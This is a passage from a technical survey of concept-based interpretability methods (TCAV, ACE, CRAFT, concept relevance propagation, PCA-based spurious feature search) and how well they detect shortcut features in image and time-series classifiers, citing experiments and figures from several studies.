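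In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of examples matters. They learned vectors for the same 32 concepts in a scene-classification network from two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. A collection used this way is called a probe dataset. The researchers compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

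The average similarity was close to zero (0.078 in the paper's text, 0.087 in its table). The two vectors for "ceiling" had a similarity of 0.267, and those for "rock" −0.024. Yet the vectors detected their concepts well within their own collections, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. Two analysts can therefore find different directions for the same concept even if both directions detect it well.

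Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect differences between the collections are responsible. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Some of the disagreement may instead come from noise in the linear classifiers. The comparison was also between vectors, and different vectors can produce similar TCAV scores. But the researchers found similar disagreement with two other concept methods. In one, the explanation for the network's "hockey arena" predictions included grandstands, goals and ice rinks with ADE20k, but playthings and roads with Pascal. The researchers recommend using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data.

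A concept can also be harder to recognise than the class it is supposed to explain. If a network identifies bathrooms more reliably than toilets, it probably does not recognise a bathroom by first recognising a toilet. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared how well concepts and classes could be recognised using average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain something above those that do not. They adjusted the scores so that rare and common items were comparable.

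For everyday scenes, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for classes. For bird species, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for classes. The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because a whole network was trained on them, while each concept was learned only by a linear model on existing features. But TCAV uses the same kind of linear model, so a concept that is hard to learn this way is likely to have a poor vector.

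This objection is weaker for artefacts, which are often visually simple. In a melanoma study in *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024), linear classifiers were 80% to 90% accurate at recognising artefacts such as rulers, but at most 75% accurate for the medical signs that doctors look for.

An analyst without a specific suspicion might test hundreds of concepts, but people cannot make good use of such a long list. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 online participants images with explanations in one of four forms. Three forms used 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants marked which concepts appeared in each image, and a formula used their answers to predict which of four classes the model had chosen. The fourth form instead showed ten example images for each class, and participants predicted the model's choice themselves.

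| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Model's choice predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Participants predicted the model's choice only slightly better with concept explanations than with example images. The difference could be due to chance, since each group had about 30 people and results varied widely between individuals. When asked how many concepts they wanted, 82% of participants chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64.

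Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using at most 32 concepts. This limit is based mainly on these preferences, since the recognition task stopped at 32 concepts. The study used explanations that add up weighted concepts, so it does not show how many separate TCAV scores a person can interpret.

### When the vector points in the wrong direction

In the two-pixel example, the brightness direction was given. TCAV has to estimate it, and a boundary that separates bright images from dark ones very well can still give the wrong direction.

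Suppose brightness raises both pixels by 1 on average, while unrelated noise has a variance of 1 in the first pixel and 4 in the second. If the noise is normally distributed and independent in each pixel, the best linear classifier divides each pixel's average change by its noise variance, which gives weights of (1, 0.25). Along this direction, model A's derivative is (1 − 0.25)/√(1² + 0.25²), or about 0.73. TCAV would therefore wrongly indicate that model A uses brightness, even though brightness doesn't affect the model's output.

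Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, demonstrate the same problem in a simulation with model A's weights and a concept in the direction (1, 1). The measured sensitivity depended on the direction of the unrelated variation. They propose a pattern-based vector, which for a concept that is either present or absent is the difference between two averages:

v = average activations with the concept − average activations without it

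In the two-pixel example this gives (1, 1), apart from sampling error, and model A's sensitivity returns to zero.

To test the idea on real networks, Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to 1% of the melanoma photographs in a skin-lesion dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. They also generated pictures of artificial birds in which a single part, such as the beak or wing, defined each species. They could then add or remove a concept in an image and record the change in activations, which gave them a true direction to compare with.

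In every convolutional layer of VGG16, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction than the vectors from linear classifiers, even though the linear classifiers were better at telling whether the concept was present. To classify the artificial birds, a network had to use the part that defined the species, so the TCAV score for that part should have been far from 0.5. For VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the linear classifiers' vectors gave scores closer to 0.5. In one VGG16 example, noise reversed the sign, so the wing that defined the species appeared to count against it. For ResNet18, both kinds of vector gave scores at the maximum distance from 0.5.

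The researchers then used the vectors to remove shortcuts by retraining the networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the artefact. For a ResNet18 that had learned the timestamp shortcut, accuracy on photographs with timestamps rose from 54% to 73% with the pattern-based vector, and to at most 60% with a linear classifier's vector. But the pattern-based correction also lowered accuracy on clean photographs from 84% to 76%, so it removed something useful too. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy rose less on photographs with timestamps, from 55% to 61%, and fell only one point on clean ones.

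### Correlated concepts, position and layers

Averaging cannot separate features that occur together in the examples. If most of the striped pictures show animals on grass, the difference between the averages also includes grass. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement. It can also arise when two features occurred together in the network's training data.

One study tested TCAV on Elements, a collection of artificial images containing shapes of different colours and textures. In one version, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. A network trained on this version had to detect striped triangles of any colour. TCAV gave high scores to "striped" and "triangle", as it should, but also to "red". In the version where colour and shape were unrelated, "red" did not get a high score.

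The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle, so Nicolson and colleagues think it probably did not use "red". This is good evidence but not proof, because a network could score red shapes slightly higher and still classify every image correctly. Recolouring the shapes would test this directly. If the researchers are right, the high concept score for "red" was the kind of false alarm that analysts looking for shortcuts have to recognise, in which a feature scores highly only because it accompanies the relevant one.

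Comparing concept vectors can reveal that concepts are linked in the training data. As red and triangles became more closely linked, the cosine similarity of their vectors increased. The vectors for colours that could not occur together often had negative similarities, so the "red" vector partly represented "not blue" and "not green".

Kim and colleagues also suggest checking a vector by ranking pictures by how closely their activations match it. When they ranked striped pictures by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, probably because the CEOs in the example pictures wore suits. They also propose relative vectors, which an analyst learns by comparing a concept with related ones, such as stripes with dots and mesh, instead of with random pictures. Relative vectors allow finer distinctions, but the score then depends on which related concepts the analyst chose.

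Position can become part of the vector in the same way. If the tag is in the lower left corner of every example, the vector may represent "tag in the lower left corner". Nicolson and colleagues produced this effect deliberately with stripes on the left or right of an image. They tested a network that had to find striped triangles on the left. The vector for stripes on the left got a high score, while the one for stripes on the right often had no significant effect.

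In a convolutional network, an analyst can check for this problem by measuring the length of the part of the vector that belongs to each cell of the layer's grid. Large values in one corner show that the vector mostly represents that corner.

The choice of layer can also change the result. For one class in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence when measured at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although linear classifiers recognised the shapes with more than 93% accuracy in every layer. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. They also prove that vectors in two layers can have exactly the same effect only if the computation between the layers has a special form, which a trained network is unlikely to have.

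They created a consistency score that is 1 when all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 when the layers are evenly split. If three of four layers agree, the score is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a network trained on ImageNet. Even splits were rare, but 23% of the Elements results and 14% of the ImageNet results scored 0.5 or less. Testing a single layer would not reveal this disagreement. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (2024) proposes a different way of computing the vectors and reports that the resulting vectors are typically more consistent between layers.

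### Concepts that do not lie on one side of a boundary

All the vectors described so far rely on a concept having a single direction. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) shows how this can fail. In its example, a network's activations place four animals at the corners of a square, with tigers and zebras at opposite corners and lions and cows at the other two. A straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, so the network can classify them all. But no straight line separates the striped animals, tigers and zebras, from the lions and cows, so no vector adequately represents "striped".

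Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the flat boundary with a curved one, which can enclose several separate clusters. The concept then becomes a region of the activation space, and their TCAR score is the share of a class that falls inside it:

TCAR score = number of class examples inside the concept region / number of class examples

They compared both scores with the share of each class that showed the concept, according to human labels. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

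| Data | Correlation for TCAR | Correlation for TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeat recordings | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird photographs | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that TCAR explains the networks more faithfully. However, their comparison is not a good test of shortcut detection, because the true share is a property of the images and would be the same for a network that ignored the concept. TCAR does not use the gradient of the class score, so it cannot measure whether the prediction depends on the concept.

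Coloured patches appear in 46% of the benign photographs in the ISIC archive, so any network whose activations clearly encode them would have a TCAR score of about 0.46 for "patch" in the benign class, whether or not it used them to make predictions. Curved regions better describe how a network represents a complicated concept, but a separate test is needed to show whether the network relies on it.

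### Scores that change from run to run

TCAV can also be unstable when a network ignores a concept. Model A's derivative along the true brightness direction is zero. TCAV counts only positive derivatives, so Model A scores 0, the same as a model in which brightness strongly lowers the prediction.

The problem is worse when the direction is estimated, because a small error can change the TCAV score from 0 to 1. An estimate proportional to (1.01, 0.99) gives a tiny positive derivative for every image and a score of 1, while one proportional to (0.99, 1.01) gives a score of 0. More examples would bring the estimates closer to (1, 1), but an estimate could still fall on either side of it.

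Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show mathematically that the variance of a concept activation vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, but that the variance of the TCAV score may not shrink if some inputs have zero sensitivity. They warn that one run could give a score of 0.7 and another 0.5. Averaging the scores of s independent runs divides the variance by s.

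Repeating the test has a cost when examples are limited, because each run then gets fewer of them and produces a noisier vector. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead use all the examples for one vector and replace the yes-or-no count with a gradual one:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α × S(x)) over the class

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the sensitivity is zero. The number α controls how steep it is. With α = 10, sensitivities of 0.01 and −0.01 count as 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0, while a sensitivity of 0.5 still counts as almost 1. Model A would then score close to 0.5 in every run if the estimated direction was nearly right.

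Schnoor and colleagues derive recommended values of α by assuming that the sensitivities are normally distributed. The smoother score reduces random variation, but it cannot correct a vector that consistently represents the wrong concept.

### Testing for rulers in skin photographs

Several of these problems appeared together when Nicolson and colleagues examined a ResNet50 they had trained to detect melanoma. They used 70 photographs for each concept and 30 different sets of random photographs. The concepts included medical signs and three possible artefacts: rulers, dark borders, and the dark corners that a circular opening leaves in a photograph.

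Irregular features, which doctors associate with melanoma, had high scores for the malignant class. These scores are weak evidence that the model used those features, because the linear classifiers behind them recognised the medical signs with only 50% to 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

Nicolson and colleagues then replaced the random photographs with ones that experts had labelled as lacking the sign. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, but vectors with opposite meanings often became the most similar to each other. For example, the vector for regular blood vessels was most similar to the one for irregular blood vessels, probably because both had the same comparison photographs. The researchers concluded that neither set of medical vectors gave meaningful TCAV scores.

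The artefact vectors were more accurate, and randomly flipping the example photographs improved them further. Weak evidence suggested that the network responded to dark corners. Rulers appeared to raise the malignant score when tested at one layer and lower it when tested at a later layer, although the accuracy of the two linear classifiers differed by less than one percentage point. TCAV could therefore neither confirm nor rule out the ruler shortcut that Nauta and colleagues had suspected in a different network.

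## Finding concepts nobody named in image classifiers

An analyst can use TCAV to test whether a classifier relies on rulers, but only after suspecting that it does. With concept extraction, the algorithm finds candidate patterns, and a person only has to decide whether the network should be using them. An engineer who has never heard of hospital tags could discover them this way, if the tags form a separate pattern and she recognises what it shows.

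The review *Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) describes two main families of extraction methods. Clustering methods sort pieces of images into groups, and factorisation methods split activations into additive parts. Concept relevance propagation instead divides a saliency map among the concepts that contributed to it.

### Sorting pieces of images into groups

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani et al., 2019) introduced ACE, a clustering method that examines one class at a time. In the paper's experiments, ACE took 50 training photographs of a class and divided each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture whole objects, parts of objects and textures. This made 7,250 segments per class.

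ACE enlarges each segment to the network's input size, fills the empty space with grey and records the activations in one layer. K-means clustering then sorts the segments into a fixed number of groups, here 25. It starts with 25 centres, assigns each segment to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its segments, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre and discards groups that come from too few photographs. Finally, it computes a TCAV score for each remaining group, using the group's segments as examples of the concept.

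For each concept, the reviewer sees a row of similar segments, the photographs they came from, and its score. For police vans, the lettering on the vehicle was important to the network but the asphalt was not, even though it appears in almost every photograph in the class. A pattern can therefore be common in a class without getting a high score.

The most important concept for the basketball class was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Nobody had planted this correlation in the data. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. The TCAV score cannot show whether the jerseys are a spurious cue, because that depends on whether the label is meant to refer to the ball or the game.

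The researchers also pasted segments from each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes they studied, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages, and jerseys seemed to be enough for it to predict "basketball". This is more direct evidence than a TCAV score that the network relies on these concepts, although the collages look very different from the training photographs.

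People could easily tell that the segments in a group belonged together. About 30 participants picked out an intruder from another concept 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. They agreed less about what to call each group. On average, only 56% used the most common word for a group or a synonym. For one group, 19 participants wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head". This matters when a concept may be a shortcut, because a reviewer who calls the jerseys "people" would test the wrong feature.

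The chosen number of groups affects which concepts ACE finds. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool based on ACE, uses 10 groups per class by default. An average group would then contain 725 of the 7,250 segments instead of 290, so a small artefact is more likely to be grouped with something else. If it lies far from that group's centre, ACE also discards it, because it keeps only the 40 closest segments. Using more groups can produce duplicates. Ghorbani and colleagues found separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny water, all with similarly high scores.

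Rare artefacts also have to survive the filter. ACE keeps a group in any of these cases:

- its segments come from more than half of the photographs;
- they come from more than a quarter of the photographs, and there are more segments than photographs;
- there are more than twice as many segments as photographs.

Suppose ACE were run on 50 of the horse photographs from PASCAL VOC, and 10 of them had the source tag. If each tag produced one segment at each of the three resolutions, the tag's group would have 30 segments from 10 photographs. The group would fail all three tests, so ACE would discard the shortcut. Ghorbani and colleagues use these tests because they assume that a pattern in very few photographs, such as the grass in a single police van picture, is unrelated to the class.

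ACE misses a change in brightness across the whole image, because the change has no outline and so never becomes a segment. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE finds only concepts that consist of groups of pixels.

### Splitting activations into parts

K-means assigns every segment to exactly one group, even if the segment shows both a wing and the water behind it. CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2023, can instead describe an image patch as a mixture of concepts. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use the same kind of factorisation. They collect the images that a network assigns to one class, crop patches from them, and record the activations in a layer where no activation is negative. The algorithm then looks for r concept vectors, w₁ to w_r, that can be added together to approximate the activations a of every patch:

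a ≈ u₁w₁ + u₂w₂ + … + u_r w_r, where no entry of any u or w is negative

The coefficients u measure how much of each concept a patch contains. Suppose a layer has three units, and the concept "wing" is (2, 0, 1) and "water" is (0, 3, 1). A patch with activations (2, 6, 3) then has a coefficient of 1 for wing and 2 for water, because (2, 0, 1) + 2 × (0, 3, 1) = (2, 6, 3). Since the coefficients cannot be negative, one concept cannot cancel another, and the reviewer can read each coefficient as an amount.

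For each concept, the reviewer sees the patches with the largest coefficients and has to work out what they share. The algorithm receives no information about which patterns are legitimate, so it treats "wing" and "water" the same way.

The user has to choose r here too. Vitry and colleagues tried several values on Waterbirds, where the backgrounds were added deliberately. A concept made up almost entirely of background appeared most reliably with at least 10 concepts and patches about 50 pixels wide. With too few concepts, the background had no vector of its own. In a second dataset, of coloured digits, using too many concepts did not help much, probably because the algorithm spread the colour over several vectors.

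Even with suitable settings, some concepts mixed two patterns. One landbird concept showed autumn leaves but occasionally included a wing with leaf-like camouflage. A waterbird concept showed coastlines but often included the edge between a bird and the sea. The coastline concept appeared in only about a fifth of the repeated runs, so a reviewer who examined a single network could easily have missed it.

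Factorisation doesn't explicitly filter out rare patterns, but it can still miss them because it minimises the total error over all patches. If an artefact appears in 50 of 10,000 patches, describing it badly adds little to that total, so the algorithm may use its limited number of vectors for more common patterns. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* that there is no guarantee that any of the resulting directions will represent a given artefact.

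Sparse autoencoders allow many more concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns a layer's activations a into a long list of features z, and then tries to reconstruct the activations from that list:

z = ReLU(Ea + b)

reconstruction = Dz + c

loss = squared reconstruction error + λ × (sum of the features)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training fits the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c. The last term of the loss penalises active features, so each image activates only a few, even if there are several times more features than original activations. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction.

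Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate patterns that share a unit. Pahde and colleagues note that treating each unit as a concept is a problem because one unit may respond to several unrelated patterns, and several units may respond to the same pattern. A reviewer examines a sparse feature as they would a CRAFT concept, by looking at the images that activate it most, but may have thousands of features to check. Pahde and colleagues suggest sparse autoencoders for future work on shortcuts but did not use them in their own experiments.

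### One saliency map for each concept

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It pauses LRP's backward pass at a chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero, and then continues the pass to the pixels. Repeating this produces one map per channel.

Under the basic LRP rule, each unit passes back fixed proportions of its relevance, so the channels' separate maps add up to the ordinary map. Suppose channel A has a relevance of 4 and channel B has 2. If a pixel receives half of A's relevance and a quarter of B's, its value is 2 on A's map, 0.5 on B's map and 2.5 on the ordinary map.

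Next to each map, the reviewer sees the dataset images in which that channel contributed most to the prediction. These examples help distinguish patterns that occupy the same pixels. On a photograph of a leopard, two channels' maps might both highlight the body, but the first channel's examples might all show spots and the second's four-legged animals. An ordinary saliency map would combine the two patterns. The reviewer still has to work out what the examples have in common and decide whether the network should use it.

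The method can use a direction instead of a single channel. Pahde and colleagues first calculate how strongly an image's activations a match a concept vector h, and then divide that number among the units:

concept score = h₁a₁ + h₂a₂ + … + h_m a_m

relevance of unit i = h_i × a_i

With activations of (2, 1, 3) and a vector of (0.5, 0, 1), the units get relevances of 1, 0 and 3, which add up to the concept score of 4. LRP then passes these relevances back to the pixels. The map shows where the concept appears in the image, but not whether the concept affected the diagnosis, because the calculation starts from the concept score instead of the class score.

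Directions often represent artefacts better than single channels do. In the last convolutional layer of a VGG16 network, Pahde and colleagues ranked skin photographs by how likely they were to contain a band-aid. The average precision was 0.98 with a concept vector and 0.32 with the best single channel. This comparison favours the vector, because the researchers fitted it to labelled examples of band-aids but used labels only to choose the channel.

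### Artefacts in medical images

Pahde and colleagues extended Reveal2Revise, a 2023 procedure that finds a shortcut, represents it inside the network, corrects the network, and tests it again. They applied it to heart recordings and three medical image datasets: skin photographs (ISIC2019), pictures of the digestive tract (HyperKvasir), and chest X-rays (CheXpert). Each image dataset already contained artefacts, and the researchers added one more to each.

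| Dataset | Artefact | Where it mainly appears | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC2019 | Black circle, as from a microscope | 20% of melanomas | Planted |
| ISIC2019 | Band-aid | Benign moles | Original |
| ISIC2019 | Ruler, skin marker | Beside malignant lesions | Original |
| ISIC2019 | Light reflection | Benign keratosis | Original |
| HyperKvasir | Timestamp | 10% of images with disease | Planted |
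| HyperKvasir | Insertion tube | Images without disease | Original |
| CheXpert | Increased brightness | 10% of X-rays with an enlarged heart | Planted |
| CheXpert | Pacemaker | X-rays with an enlarged heart | Original |

The researchers searched for unusual images and unusual concepts. To find unusual images, they clustered the saliency maps of one class, as SpRAy does. They then repeated the clustering using the relevance of each channel in a late layer, keeping each channel's highest value but not its position.

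For melanoma, clustering the saliency maps revealed the black circles, which surround the lesion in much the same way in every photograph. The photographs with rulers were scattered in that clustering, but they formed a group when the researchers clustered the channel relevances. Rulers can lie at any angle on any side of a lesion, so the saliency maps have little in common even if the same channels respond to the rulers.

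To find unusual concepts, the researchers compared channels, counting two as similar if they were relevant to the same images. Plotting these similarities for melanoma revealed outlying groups of channels that responded to rulers and to a bluish tint. DORA, a related method that compares channels by how they respond to one another's typical images, revealed rulers and white hair.

The researchers had not listed the tint or the white hair among the artefacts, so these are better examples of unsuspected finds. A person still has to judge the result. Blue areas in a lesion can be a sign of melanoma, so a dermatologist would have to decide whether the tint comes from the skin or the camera. Pahde and colleagues warn that an outlier may be a valid strategy that the network rarely uses.

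A shortcut that the network uses constantly may not be an outlier. The HyperKvasir photographs with insertion tubes formed a group, but not one separate from the rest. For such cases the researchers used prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), which sort the images of a class into typical combinations of relevant channels, called prototypes. The reviewer sees a table with example images for each prototype and channel, and the average relevance of each channel to each prototype. All the typical images of one "no disease" prototype contained the tube, although none of the channels listed for that prototype clearly represented it.

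The planted brightness was easier to find from the images than from the concepts. In a VGG16 network, the brightened X-rays formed a clear group of outliers, but no channel stood out as an outlier, and the example images for the relevant channels did not make the brightness visible. A reviewer who looked only at the concepts would probably not have guessed what they represented.

The study concludes that its methods together detected all the artefacts, although no single method did. But the researchers already knew about most of the artefacts when they interpreted the plots. For a vision transformer trained with the planted timestamps, PCX produced no prototype that focused on them. This shortcut was very strong, since the network's accuracy fell from 93% on clean images to 42% when every image had a timestamp.

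Once a reviewer has found a few images with a rare artefact, a concept vector can help her find the rest. She learns a vector from those images, ranks the other images by how well they match it, checks the highest-ranked ones, and repeats with the corrected labels. This revealed rulers and pacemakers that earlier labelling had missed. The method can't start until someone has noticed some examples of the artefact.

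Choosing the wrong layer can make the search fail. For pacemakers in VGG16, average precision was 0.16 with a vector from the fourth convolutional layer and 0.87 with one from the tenth. The maps showed that the networks responded mainly to the edge of the planted black circle, not to the whole dark area, so the networks had learned a narrower pattern than the researchers had described.

To check whether the networks relied on each planted artefact, the researchers added it to test images from every class. They then retrained the networks with a penalty on sensitivity to the artefact's concept vector. The table shows ResNet50's accuracy.

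| Planted artefact | Clean images | Images with the artefact | Images with the artefact, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black circle (ISIC2019) | 87% | 28% | 76% |
| Timestamp (HyperKvasir) | 97% | 62% | 96% |
| Brightness (CheXpert) | 81% | 44% | 79% |

The drops in the third column show that the networks relied on the artefacts, and the recovery shows that the vectors captured much of what the networks used. The saliency maps changed less. The share of LRP relevance in the area of the black circle fell only from 55% to 42%, so someone judging the correction by the map alone might have thought it had largely failed.

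In the vision transformers, by contrast, the same correction reduced measured sensitivity to the vectors to zero, but accuracy on images with the artefact rose only from 27% to 31% for the black circle and from 25% to 31% for brightness, and stayed at 42% for the timestamp. The networks must still have been using the artefacts in a way the vectors did not represent.

The study has no equivalent test for the original artefacts. The evidence for rulers, pacemakers and insertion tubes is that images or channels containing them stood out in the researchers' relevance analysis. The evidence for band-aids is stronger, because they are probably the same coloured patches that Nauta and colleagues inserted into photographs of malignant lesions.

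### Harmful features in ImageNet

*Spurious Features Everywhere* applies concept extraction to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and looks for features that make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent. The researchers did not plant any of these features in the data. They used principal component analysis (PCA), a form of factorisation that finds the directions in which data vary most and, unlike CRAFT, allows negative values.

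The method multiplies each activation in the network's last hidden layer by its weight for one class, say "hummingbird". These products, plus a constant, add up to the hummingbird score. PCA then finds the main ways in which the products vary among the hummingbird training images, so that the score becomes a sum:

class score = constant + α₁ + α₂ + … + α_D

Each α is the contribution of one component. Suppose an image has a hummingbird score of 12, made up of a constant of 9, a contribution of 4 from a component that represents bird feeders, and −1 from all the other components combined. Without the feeder component, the score would be 8.

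The researchers also generated pictures of components by starting with a plain grey image and changing it to increase α. This produces meaningless noise in an ordinary network, so they used one trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. For each class, they generated pictures for the 128 components that varied most and kept the ten whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to that class.

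A machine learning researcher then reviewed ten components per class. For each component, the reviewer saw the generated picture, the five training images with the largest contributions, and Grad-CAM maps for the component. The reviewer marked a component as spurious if the picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five images consistently contained the same thing, and the maps mostly highlighted areas outside the object. The review took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total, and identified 337 spurious components. After a second person checked them, 322 remained, in 233 classes.

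Bird feeders were one of these features. A feeder was visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images, and part of one in another 15%. Singla and Feizi had earlier examined the five most important single units for each class, but missed the feeders because those units mostly responded to similar images. PCA components are more varied because they are perpendicular to one another.

PCA can also miss features that appear in nearly every image of a class, because it describes how images differ from the class average, and such features mostly become part of that average. The basketball jerseys, present in 48 of 50 photographs, might be hard to find with PCA, though ACE found them easily. A feature in 15% of the images varies enough to get its own PCA component but could fail ACE's filter.

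To check that the features were harmful, the researchers looked for real photographs that contained the feature without the object. They ranked 9 million OpenImages photographs by the size of α and added photographs from Flickr where necessary. Four networks all labelled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus plants as koalas. They even labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. The researchers had used only one of the four networks to find the features, so the shortcuts probably come from the training data and not from a peculiarity of that network.

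Real photographs avoid the disturbance that editing can cause, but they differ in more than the feature being tested. A photograph of a feeder may contain red flowers, which the networks also associated with hummingbirds.

The researchers built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 such photographs for each of 100 features. They measured how well a network separated these photographs from real examples of the class, using AUROC, where 1 is perfect separation. The network used to find the features scored 0.630 on average. A vision transformer trained only on ImageNet scored 0.850. The score was 0.917 if the transformer had first been trained on a larger version of ImageNet, in which some of the spurious features, such as feeders and flags, have their own classes.

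These scores are useful for comparing networks, but they do not measure how often a network labels a feeder "hummingbird" in ordinary use. The researchers included a photograph only if at least two of their four networks had already misclassified it, so the test set leaves out photographs of feeders that most of the networks classified correctly.

They also removed the positive contributions of the spurious components from the class scores, without retraining. The average AUROC rose from 0.630 to 0.763 in the network used to find the features, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. When they transferred the correction to other networks, AUROC rose by 0.113 in a second network trained to resist misleading changes, but by at most 0.025 in ten networks with accuracies above 80%. The components therefore explain a good part of the first network's reliance on spurious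 features, but the matching directions in the most accurate networks explain much less.

### Using a network's errors to rank concepts

A reviewer in the ImageNet study had to examine ten components for every class. Vitry and colleagues try to shorten such lists by ranking concepts according to how they would change if the network corrected its errors. Their method needs images with ordinary class labels, but no labels for the suspected shortcut.

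Suppose a network has learned to recognise waterbirds partly from water. Most of the waterbirds it misses will be on land, and most of the landbirds it mistakes for waterbirds will be on water. Adding evidence of water could correct its prediction for a missed waterbird, and removing that evidence could correct its prediction for a misclassified landbird. A genuine feature, such as the bird's shape, should need less change, because missed waterbirds already have it and landbirds already lack it.

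The method tests this by changing the activations a instead of retraining the network:

a′ = a − d × (gradient of the classification error with respect to a)

The number d sets the size of the step. After replacing negative activations with zero, the method recalculates the coefficient of each concept. It counts a concept as active if its coefficient is above zero, and combines the changes into a score:

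added = share of missed examples in which the concept is active after the step − share before

removed = share of false detections in which the concept is active before the step − share after

bias score = (added + removed) / 2

If "water" is active in 20 of 100 missed waterbirds before the step and in 85 after it, the first number is 0.65. If it is active in 45 of 50 false detections before the step and in 10 after it, the second number is 0.70. The bias score is then 0.675. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

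The researchers tested the method on three datasets in which a feature matched the label in about 95% of the training images. This feature was added artificially in two of them, as the background in Waterbirds and the colour in the coloured digits. The CelebA photographs are unedited, but the researchers selected them to strengthen the correlation between blond hair and gender.

On Waterbirds, the high-scoring concepts mostly showed background, such as vegetation for landbirds and open water for waterbirds. To test whether the network relied on them, the researchers removed the flagged concepts from the activations and ran the rest of the network as usual. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts. The table shows accuracy for the worst group, which for Waterbirds is the combination of bird and background that the network classifies least accurately.

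| Dataset | Original network | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the method found directions the network relied on. The CelebA result is weaker evidence because the control varied between runs by about 18 percentage points on either side of its average. On the digits, removing the flagged concepts reduced performance on the worst group, though by less than removing random concepts did. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape were so entangled that removing one also damaged the other.

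The researchers also trained some networks on data in which colour did not predict the digit. These networks had no colour shortcut, so they provide a test for false alarms. No concept in them scored above 0.7, but the method's threshold is 0.55, and it flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 concepts per network, depending on the images used for the search. Removing these concepts lowered accuracy for the worst group from 88.3% to 82.4% with one set of images and to 75.5% with another.

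The method also missed the planted shortcut for the digit nine, which was usually grey, and flagged no concept for that digit in any of the ten runs. Vitry and colleagues suspect that the networks treated grey as the default, so that it produced no strong activation for the factorisation to find.

More generally, the method is limited because it learns only from errors. If every X-ray with a hospital tag comes from a patient with arthritis, the tag causes no errors on those images, so the method has little to learn from. The researchers recommend using images from a different source or images chosen to make the network fail, but someone must then find images that have the unknown feature without the usual label, or the reverse.

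The final judgement can be hard. In CelebA, the network had to recognise blond hair, yet one concept the method commonly flagged as spurious consisted of patches of blond hair. Vitry and colleagues think the concept may represent the hair's length or shape, which is related to gender, rather than its colour. The patches show both, so looking at them cannot reveal which one the concept represents. Editing the photographs to change the hair's length but not its colour would test this directly.

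## Shortcuts in time series and audio classifiers

A time series, which is a sequence of measurements such as a heartbeat trace, a machine's vibration or a sound wave, is often harder to interpret than an image. A reviewer can see that patches of blond hair show hair, even when the patches are ambiguous, but a highlighted stretch of a recording can look meaningless even to an expert. Whether an explanation exposes a shortcut therefore depends heavily on how it displays the recording.

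### A spike at a single timestep

The easiest shortcut to show is one confined to a single moment. In *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025) added a spike at the first timestep of every training recording in one class, but not in the other class or the test recordings. On GunPoint, a dataset of hand movements, a ResNet18's test accuracy fell from 90% to 49%. A network that always treated the missing spike as evidence for the other class would score about 50% if the two classes were equally common.

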